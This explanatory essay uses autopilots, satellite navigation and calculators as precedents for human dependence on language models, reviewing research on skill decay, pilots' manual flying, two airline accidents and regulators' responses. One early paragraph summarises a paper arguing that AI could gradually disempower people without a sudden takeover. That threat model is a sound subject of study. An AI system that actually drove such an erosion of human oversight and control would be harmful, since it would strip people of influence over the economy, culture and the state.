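# Autopilots, satellite navigation and calculators as precedents for dependence on language models

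## How to tell whether dependence on a tool is ratcheting

Airline pilots have handed much of the work of flying to autopilots, drivers have handed route-finding to satellite navigation, and schoolchildren have handed arithmetic to electronic calculators. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now take on writing, programming and a good deal of everyday reasoning. Psychologists, regulators, navies and schools have had decades to observe the effects of the older tools, so those cases may help in judging how language models will affect people's own abilities.

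Most reliance on tools is easy to reverse. A cook who uses a kitchen timer can go back to watching the clock. Some reliance is much harder to reverse, because the skill has faded or nobody teaches it any more. The two kinds are hard to tell apart while the tool still works, because a person with a good tool performs well whether or not they still have the skill.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could reduce people's influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without a sudden takeover by machines, and that the loss could become effectively irreversible. It describes a loop in which firms and individuals who expect automation stop investing in human skills, which makes automation more likely and more necessary. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises the paper's overall argument.

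### Dependence, and three things that can happen to it

A person or institution depends on a tool if they do a task markedly worse, or cannot do it at all, without the tool. Their unaided performance is how well they do the task without it. For example, a woman who has dialled from her mobile phone's contact list for years, and cannot ring her sister from a borrowed phone, depends on the list. That alone does not mean she is stuck, since she could learn the number in a minute.

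A dependence ratchet is a loop in which using a tool weakens the ability or the means to do without it, which increases use. Cutting back does not by itself restore the earlier state. Suppose a woman keeps a list of phone numbers. The fewer numbers she remembers, the more she uses the list, and meanwhile the printed directory goes out of print. If she then gives up the list, she will neither remember the numbers nor have anywhere to look them up. Physicists call this property hysteresis, meaning that a system's present state depends on its history, so removing a cause does not reverse its effect. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) presents a mathematical model of tool use with this property.

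Heavy reliance can also stop deepening. In stabilised dependence, unaided ability has dropped but no longer falls. The woman knows three phone numbers by heart, for example, and ten years later she still knows three. In countered dependence, a rule, exam, training duty or maintained backup deliberately limits the reliance, as when a school has every six-year-old recite a parent's number. The two can look identical from outside, but countered dependence could deepen if the school dropped the exercise.

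### How the loop could run

Dependence on a tool can ratchet only if people lose the skills they stop practicing. This loss, called skill decay, is one of the better-measured effects in this area. The usual reference is a 1998 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Arthur and colleagues, which Tatel (2023) reviews in detail in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. It used 189 data points from 53 articles that reported performance before and after a period without practice. People had lost essentially nothing less than a day after training, but after a year or more they had lost 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that loss would move someone from the middle of the freshly trained group to about its 8th percentile. Performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (1.15 standard deviations against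 0.75), and accuracy declined more than speed.

The often-cited one-year figure rests on little data. Only 2% of the data points, about four, came from gaps longer than a year, while half came from gaps of a week or less. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on much more data, 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, and estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or a little under one standard deviation over a year. Learners who did not practise lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. But that analysis covers only skills with a physical component, so it doesn't show how fast people lose the ability to do sums or construct an argument. A smaller meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average loss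 of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap. It is safe to assume that unused skills decay, but the rate is uncertain, especially for mental work.

Arthur and colleagues also counted only periods in which people did not practise at all. An accountant who checks a program's output still sees the ledgers and may correct an entry by hand, so figures for total disuse probably overstate the accountant's loss of skill. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, raise the opposite possibility, that AI assistance speeds up decay and also hides it from the user, but their paper is theoretical.

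The loop also requires that using a tool makes people more likely to use it again. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, such as writing a note or counting on the fingers. (Delegation goes further, because the person hands over a whole task or decision and accepts the output.) In a 2017 paper, Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin tested whether offloading once makes people more likely to offload again. According to Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, the publisher's release on the study, they had one group answer hard trivia questions from memory and another answer them using Google. Both groups then got easier questions and could answer them however they liked. The people who had started with Google were significantly more likely to use it again, and they turned to it faster. About 30% of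 them did not try to answer even one of the easier questions from memory.

The easy questions were very simple; one asked what a baby goat is called. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* (2016) reports that in one version of the experiment, participants still preferred Google even though they had to get up from a sofa and search on an old, slow iPod Touch. But the researchers measured what people chose to do, and people don't forget such simple facts during one experiment. The result is best read as reliance reinforcing itself through habit, without any loss of ability. The habit was also reasonable, since participants answered more accurately when they searched.

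Doubt about one's own ability can also lead to more use of a tool, and this route is closer to a true ratchet. In the experiments in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, participants learned pairs of words and could later ask for a hint. Their confidence in their own memory was a key factor in whether they asked. If a tool erodes people's ability and they notice, their doubt would lead them to use it more. Neither set of experiments follows the same people from use to lost ability to more use.

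### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this matters in industrial control rooms. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a plant because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, chiefly taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises because the plant is automated. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching will overcorrect, making the process swing around its target, and cannot tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own clumsiness. Yet a plant in trouble calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest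 investment in operator training.

This argument comes from engineering practice, and few measurements support its claims about lost skill. It also allows for other outcomes. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Those operators were evidently not coming to use the automatics more and more. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, either of which would turn plain dependence into countered dependence.

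### The trained individual, the newcomer and the institution

Dependence can lock in at three levels, and they are not equally hard to escape.

A trained individual who has let a skill lapse is probably in the best position to regain it. Tatel recounts small studies from the early twentieth century in which psychologists studied themselves. One, Swift, practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years and then retrained over 11 days. Another tested how quickly he could recover his typing after 25 years without practice, and did so again after 50 years, when he was past 80. Both had got worse, but relearning took them less time than learning had. Evidence from one or two people per study is weak, and typing is a relatively easy skill to regain. Still, the studies suggest that people can often recover a lost skill if they get the chance to practise.

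Failure to acquire means never learning a skill because the tool was there from the start, which leaves a newcomer with no earlier ability to revive. It can spread through a profession without any single person getting worse. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a similar distinction in medicine between deskilling, the erosion of a capability someone already has, and never-skilling, in which AI replaces the mental work that would have built the capability.

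Dependence might ratchet through its effect on memory. In laboratory experiments, *Google effects on memory* (2011) found that people who expected to have access to information later remembered less of it and more about where to find it. This literature calls for some caution, because *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop* could not confirm the 2011 paper's other finding, that hard questions lead people to think of computers.

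Institutions become locked into a tool when they drop the teachers, equipment or rules needed to work without it. A person can relearn a lapsed skill in weeks if somebody still teaches it, but wanting to learn does not help much once the course has closed and the last instructor has retired. Institutions can also lose a capability without knowing it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an IT services firm whose managers decided to stop using a program that had automated fixed-asset accounting and had seemed to work well. The employees' loss of skill became apparent only after the program was gone, and it disrupted both their daily work and the firm's processes.

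### Four questions for every case

These pieces give four questions to put to autopilots, satellite navigation, calculators and language models alike:

1. Does unaided performance fall because of use, or do weaker people use the tool more?
2. Does the fall lead to more use?
3. Do the means of going back disappear?
4. What happens when use is cut?

Dependence on a tool has ratcheted if using the tool erodes people's ability or means to do without it, if that erosion leads them to use it more, and if the damage remains after they cut back. If unaided ability has dropped and then levelled off, the dependence has stabilised, even if use is heavy. If people deliberately limit their reliance through a rule or a drill, they have countered the dependence. The answer may differ between individuals and the group, because veterans could keep their skills while newcomers never learn them.

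Comparing heavy users with light users will not establish that using a tool reduced anyone's ability. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that lower ability and lower confidence both predict offloading. Heavy users of almost any aid would therefore tend to do worse without it, even if using it had not reduced their ability. Stronger evidence comes from assigning people to the tool at random, or from testing the same people before and after a long period of use.

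Rising use is also weak evidence of a ratchet, because tools get cheaper and better, and employers sometimes insist on them. Better evidence would be people turning to the tool because they can no longer manage without it, or believe they cannot. But people may not know that their skills have declined. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a case study of automated knowledge work, traces a path from reliance to complacency to lost skill, and concludes that workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss. People who have not noticed a decline have no reason to rely more on the tool because of it, so in such cases habit or complacency would have to drive the ratchet.

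The loss of the means to go back is usually the easiest thing to document, because syllabuses, equipment budgets and exam rules are written down. The cause is harder to establish. An institution may close a course because the skill has already been lost and nobody can teach it, or because its managers expect a machine to make the course pointless.

Cutting people's use of a tool is the most informative test, and the one least often run outside the laboratory. Florean and colleagues ran a small version with 137 students, who planned the shortest route through a series of points on paper maps. Some students trained with a pen to mark the map and then lost it, while others trained without one and then received it. Losing the pen slowed students by roughly 67 to 75 seconds a map, but gaining it saved only about 30. The gain from introducing a tool can therefore understate the loss from removing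 it later. Students with better spatial working memory coped better with losing the pen.

A second experiment replaced the pen with visual aids built into the maps. Students who had trained with the aids and then lost them were slower than students who had never had any. Missed practice, rather than damage from the aids, may explain the whole difference, because the students without aids had spent the training session practising the harder version of the task. A slump straight after removal shows only dependence. Identifying a ratchet requires measuring for long enough to see whether ability returns with ordinary practice, returns only with deliberate retraining, or stays down. The first pen experiment lasted only 70 to 80 minutes, and Florean and colleagues describe concerns about long-term harm from offloading as still mainly speculative.

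## What autopilots did to airline pilots' flying skills

Since the 1990s, several research teams have switched off the automation in airliner simulators and watched how experienced pilots fly without it. Pilots who seldom fly by hand can mostly still control an aeroplane, though less precisely than pilots in regular practice. Many do much worse at keeping track of where they are and what comes next.

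### What the automation does and what it leaves to the pilot

Pilots can switch most of an airliner's automatic systems on and off separately. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, a height or a descent path. The autothrottle (autothrust on an Airbus) adjusts engine power, usually to hold a speed. The flight director calculates and displays the control movements the pilot should make, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow its cues. In raw-data flying, both the autopilot and the flight director are off, and the pilot must read the basic instruments and work out every correction.

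The flight management computer navigates the aeroplane. Pilots enter the whole route before departure as a series of points, with courses, heights and speeds. The computer then tracks the aeroplane's position, calculates distances and fuel use, and steers to each point in turn. Without it, pilots navigate by ground radio beacons called VORs and have to retune their equipment as they pass each one. The Boeing 747-400 also has a system that monitors the instruments and engines and displays a warning when something fails.

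The pilot still has to program these systems, supervise them and take over when they fail. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that supervising can be practice. When the computer works out where to begin the descent, the crew should check it with a rough calculation, and when it turns onto a new course, they should look at the chart. A pilot who does this practices the thinking on every flight, even if the autopilot does all the steering.

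### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Well before cockpits became highly automated, researchers were studying how pilots forget. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly a simulator on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, but their memory for procedures was significantly worse, by enough to matter in practice. Casner and colleagues took this experiment as their starting point.

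Airline pilots fly constantly, but they spend most of that time watching while the autopilot flies. To find out what this does to their skills, Casner's team put 16 working 747-400 pilots from US airlines into a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. A second pilot working with the researchers did routine jobs on request but gave no advice.

All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in raw-data flying and beacon navigation early in their careers. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to maintain their skills. Only two also switched off the flight director at least sometimes, and none practised navigating by beacons.

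The researchers first tested hand-flying. During the arrival, pilots using full automation strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds and more than 300 feet from 1 of 48 assigned altitudes. When they flew by hand with the flight director, they missed 11 speeds and 5 altitudes by those margins. When they flew by hand on raw instrument data, without the flight director, they missed 7 speeds and 5 altitudes. None of these differences was statistically significant. On the final approach, the most common error was leaving the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway, and only two of the 16 pilots made it.

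Pilots did less well on the missed approach, in which the crew abandon a landing and climb away. They missed 2 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flying conditions and 12 of 32 in the other. The paper's table lists the worse result under raw-data flying, but in the text it appears under flying with the flight director. Either way, missing more than a third of the assigned speeds is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that these skills were largely intact.

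Navigation was clearly worse. Flying without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed an arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. They still knew how to work the equipment, since 15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misplaced the point at which they should abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three descended below the minimum permitted height. Four read a required descent off the chart and said it aloud but did not carry it out, and they ended up an average of 4,686 feet from the assigned height.

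Casner's team also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned height |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
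| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they took longer to work out what it was, and in the meantime the aeroplane often went off course or close to a stall. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.) In the airspeed failure, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half of them set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest.

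About every two minutes, except during the failure tests, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something unrelated 20.0% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76), but their hand-flying was no worse. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose the ability to navigate themselves. Another possible explanation is that people whose attention drifts make more mistakes in any long simulator session, and a correlation among 16 people cannot show which is right.

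The study also has no baseline, because nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and it had no comparison group from older cockpits. The claim that the pilots lost navigation skill assumes, reasonably, that those who qualified in beacon navigation could once do it well.

### Pilots who land often and pilots who seldom do

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, published in 2014 by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, a team of researchers in Munich, compared pilots from one European airline who had a lot of recent practice with pilots who had very little. Twenty-seven were captains on long-haul Airbus A340s, who had made about three landings in the previous month. Thirty were first officers on short-haul A320s, who had made about 17. The airline picked nearly all of them at random and rostered them for the test, so confident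 hand-flyers could not volunteer.

Towards the end of a simulated flight to Munich, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to follow the instrument landing system by hand. The system uses two radio beams, the localizer for the runway's centreline and the glide slope for the descent. The cockpit display shows any deviation from them in dots, and licensing rules allow one dot. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded that limit at some point, compared with two of the 30 first officers, and the captains' typical errors were more than twice as large.

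The captains were also about 20 years older than the first officers, and their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers' had included hand-flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly separated these factors by adding short-haul captains and long-haul first officers, for a total of 126 pilots. These probably included the 57 from the earlier study, in which case the two results are not independent. The short-haul captains had been out of flight school for an average of 18 years, compared with 12 for the long-haul first officers. Even so, whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul was the strongest predictor of precision. Recent practice predicted precision significantly better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

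The difference was consistent but small in absolute terms. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalysed the same flights. In the most demanding part of the approach, between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul pilots were typically 0.12 to 0.15 dots off the centreline, and long-haul pilots 0.24 to 0.28. The long-haul pilots also moved the sidestick more, and they pushed it in two directions at once more often, which instructors discourage.

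Part of the gap may come from the aircraft, because the A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues assume pilots can fly both with similar precision, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of practice from the effect of the aircraft.

A second problem, more important here, is that both fleets have autopilots, and long-haul pilots make few landings mainly because their flights are long. The comparison therefore shows the effect of scarce practice, and automation is only one cause of that. A 1995 simulator study by Veillette, summarised by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, bears more directly on automation. In it, pilots accustomed to more automation strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path than pilots accustomed to less.

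Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, avoided differences between aircraft by testing 66 pilots who all flew Boeing 737s for one short-haul airline. The pilots had to fly a crosswind approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, then abandon the landing. Examiners rated 22% of the pilots tolerable but notably weak. Ebbatson and his colleagues published the main results in a journal in 2010.

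Total flying hours did not predict how well the pilots did. They had each flown between none and ten approaches by hand in the past month, and those who had flown more held their speed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44) and made gentler control movements. Ebbatson tested some 70 measures of performance, though, and about a dozen were significantly related to recent practice, where chance alone would produce three or four. The general pattern is probably real, but any single correlation could be a fluke, though the speed result is the strongest. Pilots who had spent more years on older, less automated aircraft made slightly more refined control movements but were no better at holding their speed or staying on the beams.

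Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported the worst performance of all. Thirty US airline pilots flew five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing, and an examiner graded each from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport licence. The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre, ranging from 3.2 for take-off to less than 2.4 for holding (flying a fixed circuit while waiting to land). Before the test, every pilot had agreed at least somewhat that they could fly such a sequence on raw data.

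Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of widebody aircraft, who seldom land, and pilots of narrowbody aircraft, who land often. This is weak evidence against the Munich results, because he tested only 12 widebody and 18 narrowbody pilots, and a five-point grading scale could easily miss a difference of a tenth of a dot.

### Is hand-flying intact or eroded?

Casner's team concluded that hand-flying skills survive automation reasonably well, but *Flying the Needles* concluded that flight deck automation erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills. The two teams disagree mostly because they measured skill differently.

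Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots off the target speed or 300 feet off the target altitude, or when the course deviation needle reached the end of its scale. The Munich team recorded the deviation continuously, in fractions of a dot. A pilot who flew the whole approach 0.28 dots from the centreline would have been among the less precise in the Munich study, but Casner's study would not have counted that deviation as an error.

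The samples differed too. Casner's pilots were volunteers who all flew the same long-range aircraft. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues argue that volunteers for such tests tend to be fairly skilled. Casner also had no comparison group of pilots in regular practice, whose results could have revealed the others' rustiness. The Munich pilots had to deal with gusty wind and low cloud.

Seven of the 27 captains broke the licensing limit, which is more serious than a loss of polish. Two of Casner's 16 pilots left the glide slope altogether, and the two proportions are not far apart for groups this small. Casner and colleagues describe the skills as rusty and recommend more raw-data practice. In both sets of results, most out-of-practice pilots can land the aeroplane by hand, but a minority fly worse than their licence allows.

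There is less evidence about pilots' cognitive skills than about their manual handling. The Munich approaches mainly tested steering, and Ebbatson says his results allow only an inference about fading cognitive skills. The claim that cognitive skills fade faster than handling therefore depends mostly on the 1971 experiment and Casner's study of 16 pilots, though it fits the broader research on skill decay.

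Newer measurements are scarce. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a report from an aviation training publisher, describes an analysis of flight data from one airline outside Europe. After disconnecting the autopilot on approach, 25 to 30% of the airline's pilots began to apply significant rudder. This is poor technique, although the landings did not necessarily count as bad. Without earlier data from the same airline, it is unclear whether the pilots lost this skill or never properly learned it.

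*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) models how often pilots need to practise but contains no new tests of pilots. Leonidov assumes that cognitive flying skills fall by about 30% in four months and credits the figure to Casner's study. But Casner and colleagues did not measure such a decline. They tested each pilot only once, and the pilots were flying throughout.

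### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Two accidents come up in nearly every discussion of pilots' skills. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues describe both as prominent disasters that indicate a lack of manual flying skills, but the findings of the official investigations are more mixed.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aeroplane climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000 and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people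 on board.

The correct response was to hold a suitable nose angle and power setting and wait. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute. The co-pilot's first large, sustained pull on the stick was therefore a failure of handling. But the BEA found that neither co-pilot had ever trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the air is thin and the aeroplane responds differently, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. This part of the accident therefore looks more like a failure to learn a skill than the loss of one through disuse.

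Confusion made things worse. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back several times, sometimes indicating that the nose should go up, and the BEA thought they might have made the pilot's inputs seem correct. Later, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low and returned when the pilot lowered the nose, so he heard it just as he was doing the right thing. In Casner's simulator, nearly every pilot facing false airspeed readings also came close to a stall, but 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, and all but one diagnosed the fault. The Air France crew's failure to recover was not typical of pilots used to automation, at least in the calmer conditions of an experiment.

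Asiana flight 214 is a clearer case of confusion about automation. On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in good weather, with the airport's glide slope beam out of service. The captain flying was new to the 777 and had an instructor beside him. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2014 that he was too high and chose an autopilot mode that made the aeroplane start to climb because of the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. He did not realise that this stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed.

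The pilot expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed, and nobody in the cockpit watched the speed closely enough. It fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137. The crew tried to abandon the landing at less than 100 feet, but the tail struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The NTSB blamed the crew for managing the descent poorly, unintentionally losing automatic speed control, failing to monitor speed and deciding too late to climb away. It also blamed the complexity of the automation and the way Boeing and Asiana had explained it. The NTSB concluded that the captain would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had done more hand-flying during his training on the 777. But he had only a few dozen hours on the type, so his lack of skill was again at least partly a matter of what he had not yet learned.

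A less famous accident fits the theory of lost skill better. Ebbatson describes the crew of an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England, who chose to fly the approach by hand in fairly benign weather. After drifting slightly high, they switched off the flight director. The pilot could not then hold a stable approach using raw instrument data. The speed fell too low, and the tail hit the runway. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The investigators considered the pilot's inadequate manual flying a significant contributory factor, but they did not establish that he had once flown better.

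Accidents are also a biased sample, because crews who take over successfully seldom attract much attention. Ebbatson describes an exception from 2008, when a flight control computer fault pitched a Qantas A330 nose down in cruise, and the crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand. Gillen mentions two failures in ten years at one airline that left pilots with raw data only, and both crews landed safely.

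### What falling accident rates can show

Flying became much safer while pilots were handing over more of their work. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that passengers' risk of death worldwide fell nearly 40-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

This is strong evidence against the idea that fading skills have made airline travel more dangerous overall. It is weaker evidence that automation made it safer, because engines, weather radar, collision and ground-proximity warnings, air traffic control and crew training all improved over the same decades. Automation very probably contributed too. In *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues found that airline pilots in a full flight simulator flew more accurately and had less work to do with more automation,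 but spent less time looking at the most important flight instruments.

The accident rate cannot show whether pilots kept their skills, because it measures how well pilots and automation perform together. If the automation fails rarely enough, pilots' unaided flying could get much worse with little effect on the accident rate.

Any loss of flying skill would most likely show up in accidents in which pilots lose control of a flyable aeroplane. Leonidov cites industry figures for 2012–16 in which loss of control in flight made up only about 3% of accidents and incidents but nearly a third of fatal accidents, with 949 deaths. In a broader count of 73 loss-of-control events from 2010 to 2024, Leonidov found that reports on 41 mentioned weak manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or improper control inputs. Only the first of these is clearly about hand-flying skill, and the count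 doesn't separate them. The large share of fatal accidents also doesn't mean that loss of control is becoming more common, because its share would grow if engineers eliminated other kinds of accident faster.

### Does use erode skill, and does lost skill increase use?

The studies of pilots partly answer the first of the four questions, whether use causes the fall in unaided performance. Lack of practice very probably lowers performance. The 1971 experiment tested the same people before and after a gap, and the later studies of working pilots support the same conclusion. Ebbatson's pilots had some say in when to disconnect the autopilot, so his result could partly reflect weaker pilots choosing more automation. That is a poor explanation of the Munich result, because airlines do not normally assign pilots to long-haul fleets on the basis of poor landing skills.

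It is much less certain how much of the loss is due to automation rather than to long flights and few landings. Ebbatson recommended following pilots as they moved from manual to highly automated aircraft, which would do much to settle this, but none of these studies did so. Such a study would still miss pilots who start out in automated cockpits. Friedrich (2021) repeats Veillette's concern that these pilots may never get the chance to develop extensive manual skills. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying holds only for people who mastered it first.

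The evidence on the second question, whether declining skill leads pilots to use automation more, comes mostly from pilots' own accounts. Many of those Ebbatson interviewed described a "catch 22". If they switched off the automation, they risked straying outside the permitted limits and adding to their workload, but if they left it on, their skills would fade. Halldale reports a newer version of this worry, in which some pilots avoid hand-flying because airlines' monitoring software flags deviations. Pilots who practise less are more likely to be flagged when they do fly by hand, which would give them more reason to avoid it. According to the same report, less experienced pilots also practise less.

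None of these studies measured whether pilots used the autopilot more after their flying skills declined. Gillen's results give some reason to doubt that a loss of confidence would lead them to do so. Most of his pilots accepted that their basic instrument skills had declined, but all of them thought they could still fly the manoeuvres, and 80% strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. How much a pilot flies by hand also depends on the route, the weather and the airline's rules. The evidence that autopilot use weakens pilots' flying skills is fairly good. It is plausible that weaker skills then lead to more autopilot use, but so far the evidence for this comes from interviews and surveys.

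## How aviation regulators responded to automation dependence

Since 2013, regulators in the United States and Europe have urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often. Nearly everything they have issued is advice, and the main exception is a US rule that makes pilots practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator. But on ordinary flights, airspace rules and many airlines' policies push pilots to use more automation.

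### The first alert and the training rule

In 1996 a team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, reported weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of what the aeroplane was doing. In January 2013 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert encouraging them to give pilots more chances to hand-fly, both in training and in service. In April the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), which cites the American alert. Neither document is mandatory for airlines.

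In September 2013 a joint working group of government and industry reported that gaps in pilots' knowledge and skills had led to more errors in hand-flying. Two months later the FAA published a training rule and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, lists six exercises that the rule added. Pilots must recover from a stall, a bounced landing and an upset, which is an unusual attitude or speed that could end in loss of control. They must also fly just above the speed that sets off the stall warning, cope without reliable airspeed readings (the fault that began the Air France 447 accident), and fly a departure and an arrival by hand.

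Most of these exercises prepare pilots for rare emergencies. The departure and arrival are closest to everyday flying and could give pilots practice at the planning and navigation that the pilots Casner studied did badly. But the FAA counts a pilot as flying manually even when some of the automation is on, so a pilot can steer by hand while the computer works out the route.

Airbus changed its training before the deadline. In 2014 it announced a course for its new A350 in which pilots spend the first simulator session flying by hand, before they learn to use the automation.

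### What the 2016 audit found

The inspector general's staff wanted to know whether the FAA was making sure that pilots could still fly manually. They visited nine of 81 airlines, chosen at random, and interviewed the airlines' managers, most of their pilot groups and the FAA offices that oversaw them.

Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automated systems 90% of the time. Nobody had checked that figure across the industry, and the FAA had no way to measure how often pilots flew by hand. Only two of the nine airlines analysed their own data on autopilot use. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its 2013 alert had led pilots to fly by hand more often.

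Training was just as hard to assess. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying manually. Only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, which means watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to judge a pilot's monitoring, beyond listening for spoken call-outs. One pilot who conducts tests on the FAA's behalf said that most candidates switch on the autopilot as early as possible to reduce the risk of a graded mistake. If that is common, the tests are a poor measure of how well pilots fly without automation.

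Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. An airline could therefore appear to follow the FAA's advice while its pilots got almost no practice. Nine airlines, some of them small charter and cargo operators, are too few to show how common such policies were.

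The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop ways to measure pilots' monitoring, and standards for deciding whether they get enough training in manual flying. The FAA refused to base training on measurements of monitoring but offered to write guidance on monitoring duties. It accepted the second recommendation and said its 2013 rule already dealt with the matter. The auditors objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule's extra exercises were enough, and they left both recommendations open.

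### The second alert and the appeal to ICAO

In May 2017, the FAA issued another non-binding safety alert for operators (SAFO), this time on proficiency in manual flying. The agency later paid the research organisation MITRE to survey airlines about what they had done in response (*SAFO Survey for Training*). Such a survey can show whether airlines changed their policies, but not whether their pilots fly better.

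In August 2019 the United States, Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago raised automation dependence with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. Their working paper, *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, asked ICAO to find out how widespread the dependency was, decide whether pilots needed new standards for manual flying, and set up a panel on training and licensing. These requests were not binding. The four countries pointed out that ICAO's standards on upset training, in force since 2014, left out many of the simulator manoeuvres that the FAA had made compulsory.

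Errors in manual flying were reported to have caused or contributed to 92% of accidents worldwide related to flight path management between 2009 and 2016. The figure is less alarming than it sounds because these are accidents in which the crew had trouble controlling the aeroplane's path or speed, so manual errors were always likely to be common among them. It also doesn't show whether such errors were becoming more common, and it covers a period before US airlines had to comply with the training rule.

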